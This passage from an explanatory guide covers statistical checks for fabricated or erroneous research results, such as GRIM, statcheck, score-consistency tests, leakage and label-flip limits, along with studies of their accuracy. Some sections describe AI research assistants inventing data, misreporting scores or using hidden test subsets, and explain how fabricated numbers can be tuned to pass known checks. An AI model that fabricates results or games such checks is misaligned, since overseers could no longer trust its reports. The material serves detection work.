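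Statcheck allows for rounding in its comparison, so it accepts a t of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom reported with "p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, but the true t could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and 2.05 gives 0.0498. If the reported t were 1.8, the p-value would be about 0.08, and statcheck would record a gross inconsistency, meaning an error that changes whether the result counts as significant.

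Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the articles whose results the program could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. As with GRIM, honest papers evidently contain many such errors.

*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* reports that the program is 96.2% to 99.9% accurate in flagging inconsistencies when it can read the results. However, the program found only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand from one set of articles, because it usually can't read tables or results that aren't in the format it requires. It can also wrongly flag p-values that researchers have corrected for running many tests. Few journals outside psychology use the required format, so a reviewer of machine-learning papers can seldom rely on the program.

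### Classification scores that contradict each other

The arithmetic behind GRIM also works for accuracy scores. Each test item is either right or wrong, so accuracy on 200 items can only change in steps of 0.5 points. An accuracy of 84.3% is therefore impossible, because 168 correct answers give 84.0% and 169 give 84.5%. When accuracy is reported to one decimal place, the check can find errors on test sets of up to nearly 1,000 items.

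A score of 84.3% may still have an innocent explanation. It could be the average of five runs on those 200 items, with 843 of the 1,000 answers right. Or the scoring program may have skipped two answers it couldn't read, leaving 167 right out of 198, which is also 84.3%. Asking about the number is useful in either case, because a report should mention both averaging and skipped items.

Papers usually report several scores for each model, and these constrain one another. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed tests of whether such scores are consistent for models that sort items into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model identifies as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. The F1 score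 combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

*mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes the free software for these tests, gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. The reported sensitivity is 0.81, the accuracy 0.8464 and the F1 score 0.4894. The sensitivity means that the model identified 81 positive cases. The accuracy means that it got 931 of the 1,100 cases right, so it must have cleared 850 negative ones. That leaves 19 missed cases and 150 false alarms, and the F1 score has to be:

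F1 = (2 × 81) / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894

If the report gave any other F1 score, at least one of the numbers would be wrong. The general method tries every possible number of true positives and, for each, looks for a number of true negatives that fits all the scores. It covers 20 kinds of score.

Unlike the tests on Mendel's peas, this one involves no probability. If no counts fit, the experiment as described did not produce the scores. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the error is in the scores or in the description.

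Averages over several test sets are harder to check, because each set has its own unknown counts. Fazekas and Kovács check them with integer programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. This check works only for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and the average of the last two. In one of their examples, with five test sets of about 300 items each, an average accuracy of 0.8290 is compatible with the other scores but 0.8280 is not.

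Their cases suggest that most inconsistencies come from unclear methods. In earlier work, they tested 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. These photographs show a disc on an empty background that makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some researchers scored only the disc, while others included the background, which raises the accuracy because it is easy to classify. About 30% of the scores fitted neither method. The rest fitted one of the two, so the papers' rankings relied on scores that weren't comparable.

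Fazekas and Kovács also selected ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions and could test seven of them. Two had no inconsistencies, three had a few that might be typing errors, and two had more serious ones. An unusual way of weighting the scores explained the problem in one of the last two.

### Near-perfect prediction and data leakage

Some predictions look too accurate because the outcome depends on factors missing from the data. If an assistant reports 95% accuracy in predicting premature births from electrical recordings of the uterus, a reviewer should suspect data leakage before concluding the problem is solved.

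Several research groups reported almost perfect results on this task, using a dataset of 38 premature and 262 full-term births. Another team rebuilt the methods of 11 papers and concluded that leakage was the most likely cause. Because premature births were rare in the data, the original researchers had created artificial examples by blending real ones. This is a legitimate way to train a model, but they appeared to have done it before separating the training data from the test data, so the training data contained examples closely related to those in the test data.

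Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion about one of these papers from its scores alone. The paper reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33% from five-fold cross-validation. They tried all 918 ways of distributing the births among the five parts, and none could produce those scores. But the scores were possible with 244 premature births, the paper's count after it added artificial examples.

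A reviewer can get most of the way there with a pocket calculator. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them, and its position shows the share of positive cases in the test data:

share of positives = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

Here the formula gives (97.33 − 94.47) / (97.33 − 91.39), or about 48%. Only 13% of the births in the real dataset were premature, but with 244 premature births the share would be 48%. The formula is only approximate for averages over several test sets, but that error is much too small to explain the gap between 13% and 48%.

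Kapoor and Narayanan drew attention to such errors in 2023 with *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Reviewers have since gained faster ways to find them than rebuilding each method, including these consistency tests and programs that search the code, such as the VeriLoop checker. High accuracy is a reason to look for leakage but doesn't prove it, because the task may be easy or the assistant may have swapped the real data for an easier set. The effect of leakage can also be too small to notice, such as an increase in accuracy from 71% to 76%.

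### Limits set by wrong labels

Reviewers can be more definite when they know the attainable limit. As in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, flipping 30% of the test labels at random in a yes-or-no task limits even a perfect model to an expected score of 70%. More generally, if a model gets a share a of the true answers right and an overseer flips a share f of the labels, its expected score is:

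a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

With 30% of the labels flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time should score about 66%.

Suppose an assistant reports 71%. Whether this is suspicious depends on the number of test items, n, because the standard error of a 70% score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The table shows how often a perfect model would score 71% or more by luck.

| Test items | Standard error | Distance of 71% above the limit | Chance of 71% or more |
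|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.05 points | 0.5 standard errors | 1 in 3 |
| 2,000 | 1.02 points | 1.0 standard errors | 1 in 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 2.2 standard errors | 1 in 70 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 points | 4.9 standard errors | 1 in 2 million |

The reviewer therefore needs to know how many items the assistant used, which may differ from the number it received. In that experiment, the one Agent Laboratory run that reported 71% had used an undisclosed subset of the test data. The digits of the scores sometimes reveal such a subset. With 500 items, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, so scores like 70.2%, 68.6% and 71.0% suggest a small test set. The best of many runs on different random test sets can also exceed the limit by luck.

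The table assumes that each label had a 30% chance of being flipped, so the share of wrong labels could be slightly higher or lower than 30%. An overseer who kept a list of the flipped labels can remove this uncertainty by counting them. If exactly 3,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 70% on the full set, and a model with no information about which labels are wrong has almost no chance of scoring 71%.

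Real datasets contain wrong labels too, but nobody knows exactly how many, and the mistakes may follow a pattern. If the people who labelled a set of photographs often mistook wolves for dogs, a model can learn to make the same mistake and legitimately score above the supposed limit.

### Limits set by hardware

For computer programs, the hardware sets a minimum running time. A processor can perform only so many operations per second and can move only so much data to and from its memory, so the running time must be at least as long as both of these:

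- the number of operations divided by the processor's maximum rate
- the amount of data divided by the maximum transfer speed

A program that adds two lists of a billion four-byte numbers has to read 8 gigabytes and write 4. On a processor that can transfer 2,000 gigabytes per second, this takes at least 6 milliseconds. If an AI assistant reports 1 millisecond, the program probably didn't do all the work, or the timer stopped too early. The program that scores the assistant's work may also be at fault, as it was with the speed-ups that the company Sakana AI announced in 2025.

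Reviewers should compare running times with the attainable limit, because a speed-up alone can mislead them. A badly written program may be easy to make 100 times faster, but if the original already ran at 5% of the hardware's maximum speed, a program that does the same work can be at most 20 times faster. A similar limit applies when an assistant improves only one part of a program. If that part took 80% of the running time, the whole program can become at most five times faster, even if the part now takes no time.

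These limits apply to a particular method. A cleverer algorithm may need fewer operations, and a small input may still be in the processor's fast cache from an earlier run. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to read the code and repeat the measurement, but this check won't catch an invented time that is slower than the limit.

### Building a limit into the task

An overseer can create a limit before the assistant starts work. With flipped labels, the procedure could be:

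1. Choose the share of test labels to flip, and write down the highest score this allows.
2. Flip the labels at random, and keep the list where the assistant can't read it.
3. Require the model's prediction for every item as well as the overall score.
4. Score the flipped and unflipped items separately.

The last step can expose leakage even when the overall score is below the limit. A model that gets 85% of the true answers right should agree with only about 15% of the flipped labels, for an overall score of 64%. If it agrees with 35% of them, its overall score is still only 70%. Because the flips were random, the model is very unlikely to have matched that many without some information about the test labels.

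An overseer could set limits for other tasks too, for example by asking for predictions of a column of coin tosses, which no honest method should get right much more than half the time, or by calculating a program's minimum running time in advance. Wrong labels make it harder to tell good models apart, so it may be better to flip only a small share of the labels or to use a separate copy of the test. The overseer also has to read the assistant's methods, because an assistant that notices the bad labels, corrects them and says so can honestly report a score above the limit.

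### Invented numbers that pass

An AI assistant can easily avoid impossible numbers by inventing the raw data and analysing them with ordinary software. If it generates 28 whole-number answers and calculates their mean, standard deviation and p-value correctly, the results will pass GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of AI-fabricated tables, notes that such tools were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model.

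These checks don't seem to separate human fraud from honest work very well either. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with similar articles that weren't retracted. In the retracted articles, 98.0% of the testable means passed GRIM, compared with 98.5% in the others. Statcheck found minor errors in 5.9% of the retracted articles' results and 9.3% of the others'. Crone had to infer many of the group sizes, so the GRIM figures are uncertain, but they give no reason to treat a pass as a sign of honesty.

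Numbers from the wrong experiment will often pass this check too. *Beyond fabrication* traced 256 numerical claims in papers by AI agents and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones matched a value in the agent's files, but from a different experiment, measure or run. If an assistant reports one model's accuracy as another's, and both were tested on the same 200 items, the number is still possible.

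An attainable limit likewise reveals only claims that exceed it. On the task with a limit of 70%, an assistant that never trained a model could report 68%, and no calculation based on the limit would expose the problem. The overseer would need to see the model's individual predictions or run the code to find out.

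## How well the tests separate fabricated from genuine data

To measure how often a test catches fabricated data, researchers need data they know to be fabricated. Exposed frauds are a biased sample, because nobody knows what the undetected ones look like. In two experiments reported in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (2020), Hartgerink avoided this problem by paying psychologists to fabricate data. Hartgerink and three co-authors first released the experiments in 2019 as *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*.

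### Psychologists who fabricated data on request

The first experiment used the anchoring effect, people's tendency to base an estimate on a number they have just seen. For example, people tend to guess a greater height for Mount Everest if they are first asked whether it is higher than 14,000 metres.

Thirty-nine psychologists each invented the results of four anchoring studies, making up 32 means and standard deviations. The numbers had to include a significant anchoring effect and no difference between men and women, and a spreadsheet showed immediately whether they did. Each psychologist could earn a $30 gift card, with another $50 for the three whose data were hardest to detect as fabricated. The genuine results came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, an international project that repeated well-known psychology experiments and published its data.

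The second experiment used data on individuals. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they respond more slowly when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. Twenty-eight researchers each invented data for 25 people, giving each person a mean response time and a standard deviation for matching and for mismatched colours. The researchers received €100, could win €100 more, and had until a scheduled interview to finish. Hartgerink compared the invented datasets with 21 genuine ones from a later Many Labs project.

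The table gives the AUC of each method, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Anchoring (39 fabricated, 36 genuine) | Stroop (28 fabricated, 21 genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance analysis: standard deviations too similar | 0.26 to 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Effect size: effects too large | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Multivariate association: unusual correlations | Not tested | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Reversed Fisher: too many p-values near 1 | 0.50 and 0.52 | Not tested |
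| First digits | Not tested | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Last digits | Not tested | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Several methods combined | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.96 |

The fabricators tended to exaggerate effects. Their median anchoring effect was 0.89, compared with 0.66 in the genuine data, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a perfect relationship. In the Stroop experiment, only three of the 28 fabricated effects fell within the range of the genuine ones.

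The psychologists were much better at fabricating results that were supposed to show no effect. The reversed Fisher method, which is related to Carlisle's test for groups that are too well balanced, tests whether p-values cluster near 1. It did no better than guessing, because the psychologists didn't make the men and women in their anchoring studies unusually similar.

How well variance analysis, the approach Simonsohn used on the hot sauce study, worked depended heavily on which standard deviations Hartgerink compared. The planned analysis pooled all 16 standard deviations from each set of four studies, although some were in miles and others in numbers of babies. One version had an AUC of 0.26, so it usually ranked the genuine data as more suspicious than the fabricated data. Another version flagged all 75 datasets.

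Hartgerink then compared only groups that had answered the same question after seeing the same anchor, which raised the AUC to 0.76 or 0.83, depending on the measure of spread. At a cut-off of p < 0.01, this analysis flagged nine of the 39 fabricated datasets and none of the genuine ones. These figures are probably optimistic, since Hartgerink chose the grouping after seeing the planned analysis fail. The Stroop experiment was a fairer test because it used the measure of spread that had worked better in the first experiment.

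Even the perfect score in the Stroop experiment depended on comparing the fabricated datasets with genuine ones. Every dataset, including the genuine ones, had a p-value of 0.006 or less, so a reviewer using a conventional cut-off would have accused all 49 researchers and laboratories of fabrication. A reviewer who has one suspicious dataset and nothing to compare it with can't rely on that score.

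The test of first digits failed for a similar reason. It relies on Benford's law, which holds for many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large. The law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Response times cover too narrow a range for the law to apply, since nobody responds in under 50 milliseconds and few people take more than 2,000. The genuine averages broke the law even more clearly than the invented ones did. The last digits, which should be spread almost evenly from 0 to 9, did not distinguish the two sets either, because the fabricators' digits were spread about as evenly as the real ones.

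Testing multivariate associations worked better. In genuine Stroop data, a person's average response time is correlated with how much their times vary, and someone who invents the two numbers separately can easily get the relationship wrong. The AUC for this correlation was 0.82 for matching colours and 0.83 for mismatched ones. The method needs genuine data on the same task to show what the correlation should be.

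Some of the psychologists used random number generators, as an AI assistant that simulates data in code would. In the anchoring experiment, the AUC for effect size averaged 0.60 for the 11 who did so and 0.80 for the 28 who didn't. In the Stroop experiment, random number generators made no consistent difference. The groups are too small to establish whether using a generator makes fabricated data harder to detect, and neither experiment included data made by AI.

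### Retracted papers

Crone tested some of the same methods on real cases, comparing 70 retracted psychology articles with 366 controls, mostly from the same journals and years.

Effect size again worked best. The median difference between groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted articles and 0.57 in the controls. Of the 36 retracted articles with enough data for a test, 19 had significantly larger effects than their own controls. The reversed Fisher method flagged none of the retracted articles it could test and 3.1% of the controls. GRIMMER, like GRIM, barely distinguished retracted articles from controls. Of the testable results, 97.6% passed in the retracted articles and 98.5% in the controls.

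A sensitivity of 19 in 36 is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. Crone didn't test individual control articles against one another, so nobody knows how many genuine articles the same procedure would flag. The procedure also treats several effects from one article as independent, which makes a significant difference too easy to find.

The effect-size method might look better in Hartgerink's experiments than in Crone's sample for several reasons, one of which is the comparison data. Many Labs published its results however they turned out, but journals prefer large effects, so the effects in Crone's controls were probably inflated too. Crone cites a survey of psychology research in which the typical effect was about 0.32 standard deviations, well below the controls' 0.57.

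Hartgerink's volunteers also differed from the people who fabricated data in the retracted articles. The volunteers invented all their data, for a small reward and for a fixed set of hypotheses. Some of the retracted articles contain real data that was altered and may still have many of its natural patterns. Real fabricators can also choose what to study and spend months on the numbers.

However, Crone's sample may make effect size look more useful than it is. Large effects helped expose Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data for 55 studies and had many papers retracted. If large effects make exposure more likely, retracted papers will have larger effects than undetected fabricated ones. The 70 articles also probably come from far fewer than 70 fabricators.

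The poor result for the reversed Fisher method is also uncertain, because Crone ran it on every p-value statcheck found, including those for effects the researchers expected to be real. But Hartgerink tested the method under much better conditions, and it failed there too.

### Clinical trials and raw data

Medical journals can sometimes obtain individual patients' records, which give reviewers many more patterns to check. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to that journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 73 and judged 43 fatally flawed, calling these 43 "zombie" trials.

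Carlisle's own test of baseline tables missed most of the trials with false data. With a cut-off of 0.01 or less for the combined p-value, it flagged only 12 of those 73 trials, a sensitivity of 16%. It also flagged about 13 of the 453 trials in which he found nothing wrong, or 3%, so about half of its 25 flags were right.

Carlisle found false data much more often in trials for which he had the raw patient data (67 of 153, or 44%) than in the others (6 of 373, or 2%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he first requested raw data only from trials that had already raised suspicion. But after the journal began to request it routinely from seven countries, the rate among trials with raw data was still 43%.

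Carlisle found copied blocks of patients in one 536-row spreadsheet only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. The journal had already published that trial. Summary figures are occasionally as revealing. Another trial reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, that would happen in about one in four billion trials.

These figures depend on one person's judgement. Carlisle knew who had written each paper and where, and he acknowledges that his threshold for calling a trial a "zombie" is a matter of opinion. He also missed some false data on first reading, so the true number may be higher.

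In *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023) had a reviewer apply a structured set of checks to 13 trial datasets without knowing which were suspect. The reviewer rejected all five with known problems and accepted all eight without. This is encouraging, but with so few datasets the 95% confidence intervals include a sensitivity as low as 48% and a false positive rate as high as 37%. Hunter and colleagues also point out that the eight accepted trials could contain undetected problems.

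### How much a flag should count

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of fabricated papers and 5% of genuine ones. If 2% of 10,000 papers are fabricated, it will flag 160 fabricated papers and 490 genuine ones, so only about 25% of the flagged papers will be fabricated.

The 2% base rate comes from surveys in which about that share of scientists admitted to misconduct such as fabricating data, and the share of papers could be quite different. The base rate may be much higher for AI-made research. Of the human reviews that *FARS* reports, 16.7% recorded a formal integrity violation and 44.0% described at least one integrity failure. Not all of these failures are fabrication, but they show how widely the base rate could vary. The table shows the same test at several base rates, including 59%, the share fabricated in a collection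 of AI-written papers.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged paper is fabricated | Chance that an unflagged paper is fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 16.7% | 76% | 4% |
| 44% | 93% | 14% |
| 59% | 96% | 23% |

When 59% of papers are fabricated, a paper that passes the test is almost as likely to be fabricated as a flagged paper is when 2% are. A reviewer who investigates only flagged papers would therefore miss a lot of fabrication in a collection with the higher rate.

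The likelihood ratio describes the strength of a flag separately from the base rate. It is the share of fabricated papers that the test flags, divided by the share of genuine papers that it flags. A reviewer can multiply it by the odds of fabrication before the test:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is 80% / 5%, or 16. A base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. After a flag, the odds become 16 to 49, which is the same 25% probability. For a paper that passes, the ratio is 20% / 95%, or 0.21, so passing cuts the odds to about a fifth.

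Many real tests are weaker than this. When Hartgerink applied the reversed Fisher method to differences between men and women, it flagged 12 of the 39 fabricated datasets and 6 of the 36 genuine ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which would raise a 2% chance of fabrication to less than 4%. Carlisle's baseline test has a ratio of about 5.7 on the trials he examined, which would raise 2% to about 10%. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was much more sensitive than the baseline test, but its ratio was only 2.6 because it flagged so many sound projects.

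When fabrication is rare, lowering the false positive rate makes a test's flags more reliable than catching every fake does. Hartgerink calculated that if 2% of papers were fabricated, a test that caught every fake but also flagged 5% of genuine papers would be right about only 29% of the papers it flagged. A test that caught 80% of the fakes and flagged 1% of genuine papers would be right about 62%.

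### Combining several tests

If two tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 16 both flag a paper, multiplying the ratios gives 256, which raises a 2% chance of fabrication to 84%. Multiplying is correct only if the tests are independent among genuine papers and also among fabricated ones.

In practice, different tests often react to the same feature of a paper. If an honest researcher mislabels standard errors as standard deviations, the effects will look too large, which triggers one test, and the groups in the baseline table may look too different, which triggers another.

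Suppose that, among papers the first test has flagged, the second test flags 90% of the fabricated ones and 40% of the genuine ones, instead of the usual 5%. The second flag then has a ratio of 90% / 40%, or 2.25. Together the two flags have a ratio of 36 instead of 256, and the chance of fabrication is 42%. If the tests always agreed, the chance would stay at 25% after the second flag. To combine tests properly, a reviewer needs to know how often they agree on both genuine and fabricated papers.

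Adding tests can also make detection worse. Hartgerink combined p-values with a formula from Fisher:

χ² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

The combined test statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if the k tests are independent and nothing is wrong with the data. In the anchoring experiment, the best combination reached an AUC of only 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the best variance analysis alone, because the reversed Fisher results added mostly noise. In the Stroop experiment, the combination reached 0.96, but the variance analysis alone separated fabricated from genuine data perfectly.

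When a suspected researcher has several studies, Hartgerink recommends trying a range of tests on one study and then applying only the successful ones to the rest, where they could still fail. Hartgerink also warns against requiring every test to flag the data, since fabricated data can look normal in some respects.

The opposite policy, treating any single flag as suspicious, quickly produces false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of genuine papers and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of k tests will flag a genuine paper is:

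1 − 0.95^k

If a reviewer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, 40% of genuine papers will fail at least one. If 2% of papers are fabricated, fewer than one flagged paper in 20 would be fabricated, even if the tests caught every fabricated paper. A reviewer can bring the overall false-positive rate back to about 5% by using a 0.5% significance threshold for each test, but will then miss more fabrication.

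Long checklists also flag many trials that reviewers end up keeping. When Hunter and colleagues tried their checks on 73 trials with raw data, 57 of the trials (78%) had at least one possible problem. Most of the problems were minor issues or honest errors that the investigators could resolve, and the team excluded only three trials. The checks improved the data, but a single concern was weak evidence that a trial was untrustworthy.

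### The dispute over automatic screening

*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* argues against applying these methods widely or automatically, because fabricated data may be irregular in one respect but not in another. It also warns that wrong assumptions can cause many false positives or missed cases, so it recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic. Both kinds of error occurred in the anchoring experiment. Hartgerink also criticises Carlisle's 2017 analysis of 5,087 published trials for using a method that had worked in one fraud case without checking how it performs on ordinary trials. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that more than 80 of those trials had extreme p-values and that some of the data might have been "deliberately falsified", which shows how easily readers can take a statistical flag as an accusation.

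The number of false alarms also grows with the number of papers. If 2% of the nearly 29,000 submissions to the 2026 AAAI conference were fabricated, a test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 460 fabricated papers and 1,420 genuine ones, and someone would have to investigate them all.

Supporters of screening reply that waiting for suspicion to arise is worse. Carlisle points out that journals often retract false studies years after publication, when other people have already relied on them. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* gives the example of papers that had informed World Health Organization (WHO) advice on giving oxygen during surgery. Journals have since retracted the papers, and the WHO has revised its advice. Andrew Klein, the editor of *Anaesthesia*, called the screening method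 "fundamental to any and all medical papers being published".

Screening can also find serious problems that aren't fraud. *Catching the fraudsters in medical research* (Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, 2019) reports that Carlisle's method flagged an influential trial of Mediterranean diets as unlikely to have been properly randomised. The researchers retracted their paper and published a new version.

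The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Hartgerink accepts the more successful tests as a first screen during peer review, provided that other kinds of evidence support any conclusion and a second researcher who doesn't know the test results examines the data. Carlisle's results are a strong reason not to rely on his own baseline test, because *Anaesthesia* would have missed most of the trials with false data if it had requested raw data only after a low p-value. Carlisle recommends that editors review the raw data of every randomised trial before publication. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that, from June 2023 to February 2024, the journal requested data and code for every trial it sent to reviewers.

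Automatic screening is easier to defend when it includes a good comparison group. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* notes that American and European regulators recommend statistical monitoring of trials run at several hospitals. The hospitals all follow the same protocol, so each one's data can be checked against the others' to see roughly what genuine data should look like. Someone overseeing AI research assistants could create a similar comparison by giving several of them the same task, but this would fail if they all fabricated data in the same way.

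Publishing the tests also helps fabricators. Hartgerink acknowledges that someone could adjust invented data until they pass, but argues that secrecy would do more harm because fewer people would be able to investigate. An AI assistant with access to the software could do this in seconds, so passing is weaker evidence that the data are genuine if the assistant knew which tests the reviewer would use.

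A false alarm can damage a researcher's career, but a reviewer can often check a flagged AI result by rerunning the code. *TAB-AUDIT* recommends its own detector of AI-fabricated tables only for choosing papers for manual review, and warns against using its flags as accusations or to estimate how common fabrication is. With the test in the example above and a 2% base rate, a reviewer would need to rerun about four flagged studies for each fabricated one found.

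## When experts' intuition about a result can be trusted

An investigation often starts when someone who knows the field feels that a result looks wrong, before anyone has run a test. Simonsohn, for example, tested the hot sauce study after its standard deviations struck him as odd. Such a feeling can come from long experience with real data or from mere surprise at something unfamiliar, and the person who has it can't easily tell which.

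### Two conditions for reliable intuition

Two psychologists with opposite views of expert judgement, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried to work out when it deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern they have learned, much as a child recognises a dog. They concluded that this works only under two conditions:

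- The environment contains regular cues to what is going on or what will happen next.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature.

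Research review partly meets the first condition, because real data have regular features, such as the link between people's average response times and how much those times vary. Feedback is the greater problem, because a reviewer who distrusts a paper usually recommends rejection and never learns whether the suspicion was right. If the reviewer trusts a fabricated paper, the fabrication may be discovered years later or not at all.

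Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Reviewers who investigate only the papers they distrust can be misled in a similar way, because they remember the problems they found without learning how many they missed. Unlike the physician, though, they don't cause the problems they find.

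A strong feeling of certainty is little evidence that an intuition is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. This makes confidence an especially poor guide to suspiciously clean results, where everything fits together. Skill in one task also may not extend to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who can be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at judging signs of fraud, although their only source for this is a personal communication from another researcher.

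Even statisticians have poor intuitions about chance. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked a group of them, including two textbook authors, what sample sizes they would use in realistic studies. The statisticians relied on intuition and did not apply rules they certainly knew. An expert who feels that five scores are too similar should therefore calculate how much variation to expect.

### How well people predict replication

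Replication projects provide some of the best evidence on scientists' intuitions about results. Researchers repeat published experiments with new participants, and before they announce the outcomes, other scientists forecast which findings will replicate. The forecasters answer surveys or trade in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if the finding replicates. A price of 0.70 means roughly that the traders see a 70% chance that it will.

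Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. The table shows how often the forecasts correctly put a finding's chance of replicating above or below 50%.

| Forecasting project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics (Camerer and colleagues) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
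| Psychology, Many Labs 2 (Forsell and colleagues) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

In economics, the forecasters did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate. Across the four projects they were too optimistic, with an average market price of 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings that the markets expected to fail replicated, while about a third of the other 72 failed.

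People without specialist training can also predict, to some extent, which results will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, gave short descriptions of 27 studies to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. The participants predicted correctly 59% of the time, or 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Agreement among them helped predict the outcome. Nine of the ten studies that most people expected to replicate did so, and none of the four that most people doubted did. Opinion was divided on the other 13, and five of those replicated.

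Experience in forecasting may add little. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced judges, who averaged only 0.57. Larger efforts have not raised accuracy much. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, people assessed 3,000 papers by trading or structured group discussion. On the 37 findings used to check the forecasts, both methods had an AUC of 0.76. Trading classified 73% of the findings correctly, and group discussion 68%.

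### The cues that carried information

Surprising claims are one useful warning. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and colleagues concluded that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate. Base rates help explain why. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber and colleagues estimated that the typical hypothesis in the psychology studies they examined had a 9% chance of being true before anyone tested it. A significant result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would raise that chance to only about 61%. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects that hypotheses are rarely just true or false, so these probabilities are best treated as a rough illustration.

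Weak evidence is another warning that a finding may not replicate. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. A rule based only on this cutoff would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) also found that such a rule did nearly as well as traders.

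The type of claim also matters. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) found that only eight of 41 interaction effects replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other findings. In an interaction effect, one factor changes the effect of another, as when a treatment works only for women. Researchers who fail to find a general effect sometimes look for one in part of their data, which could explain some of the difference. Interactions also need larger samples, so some of the replications may have been too small to detect them.

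### Forecasts by language models

Language models can sometimes beat experts at guessing results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) describes a test using pairs of abstracts, one with the real result and the other with an altered one. Lane, in *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*, explains that the researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model, given the background and method, and took the less surprising one as its choice. This is a good way to find out what the literature would lead someone to expect, but it would be poor at catching fabrication, because an invented result that matches expectations would look more genuine than a surprising real one.

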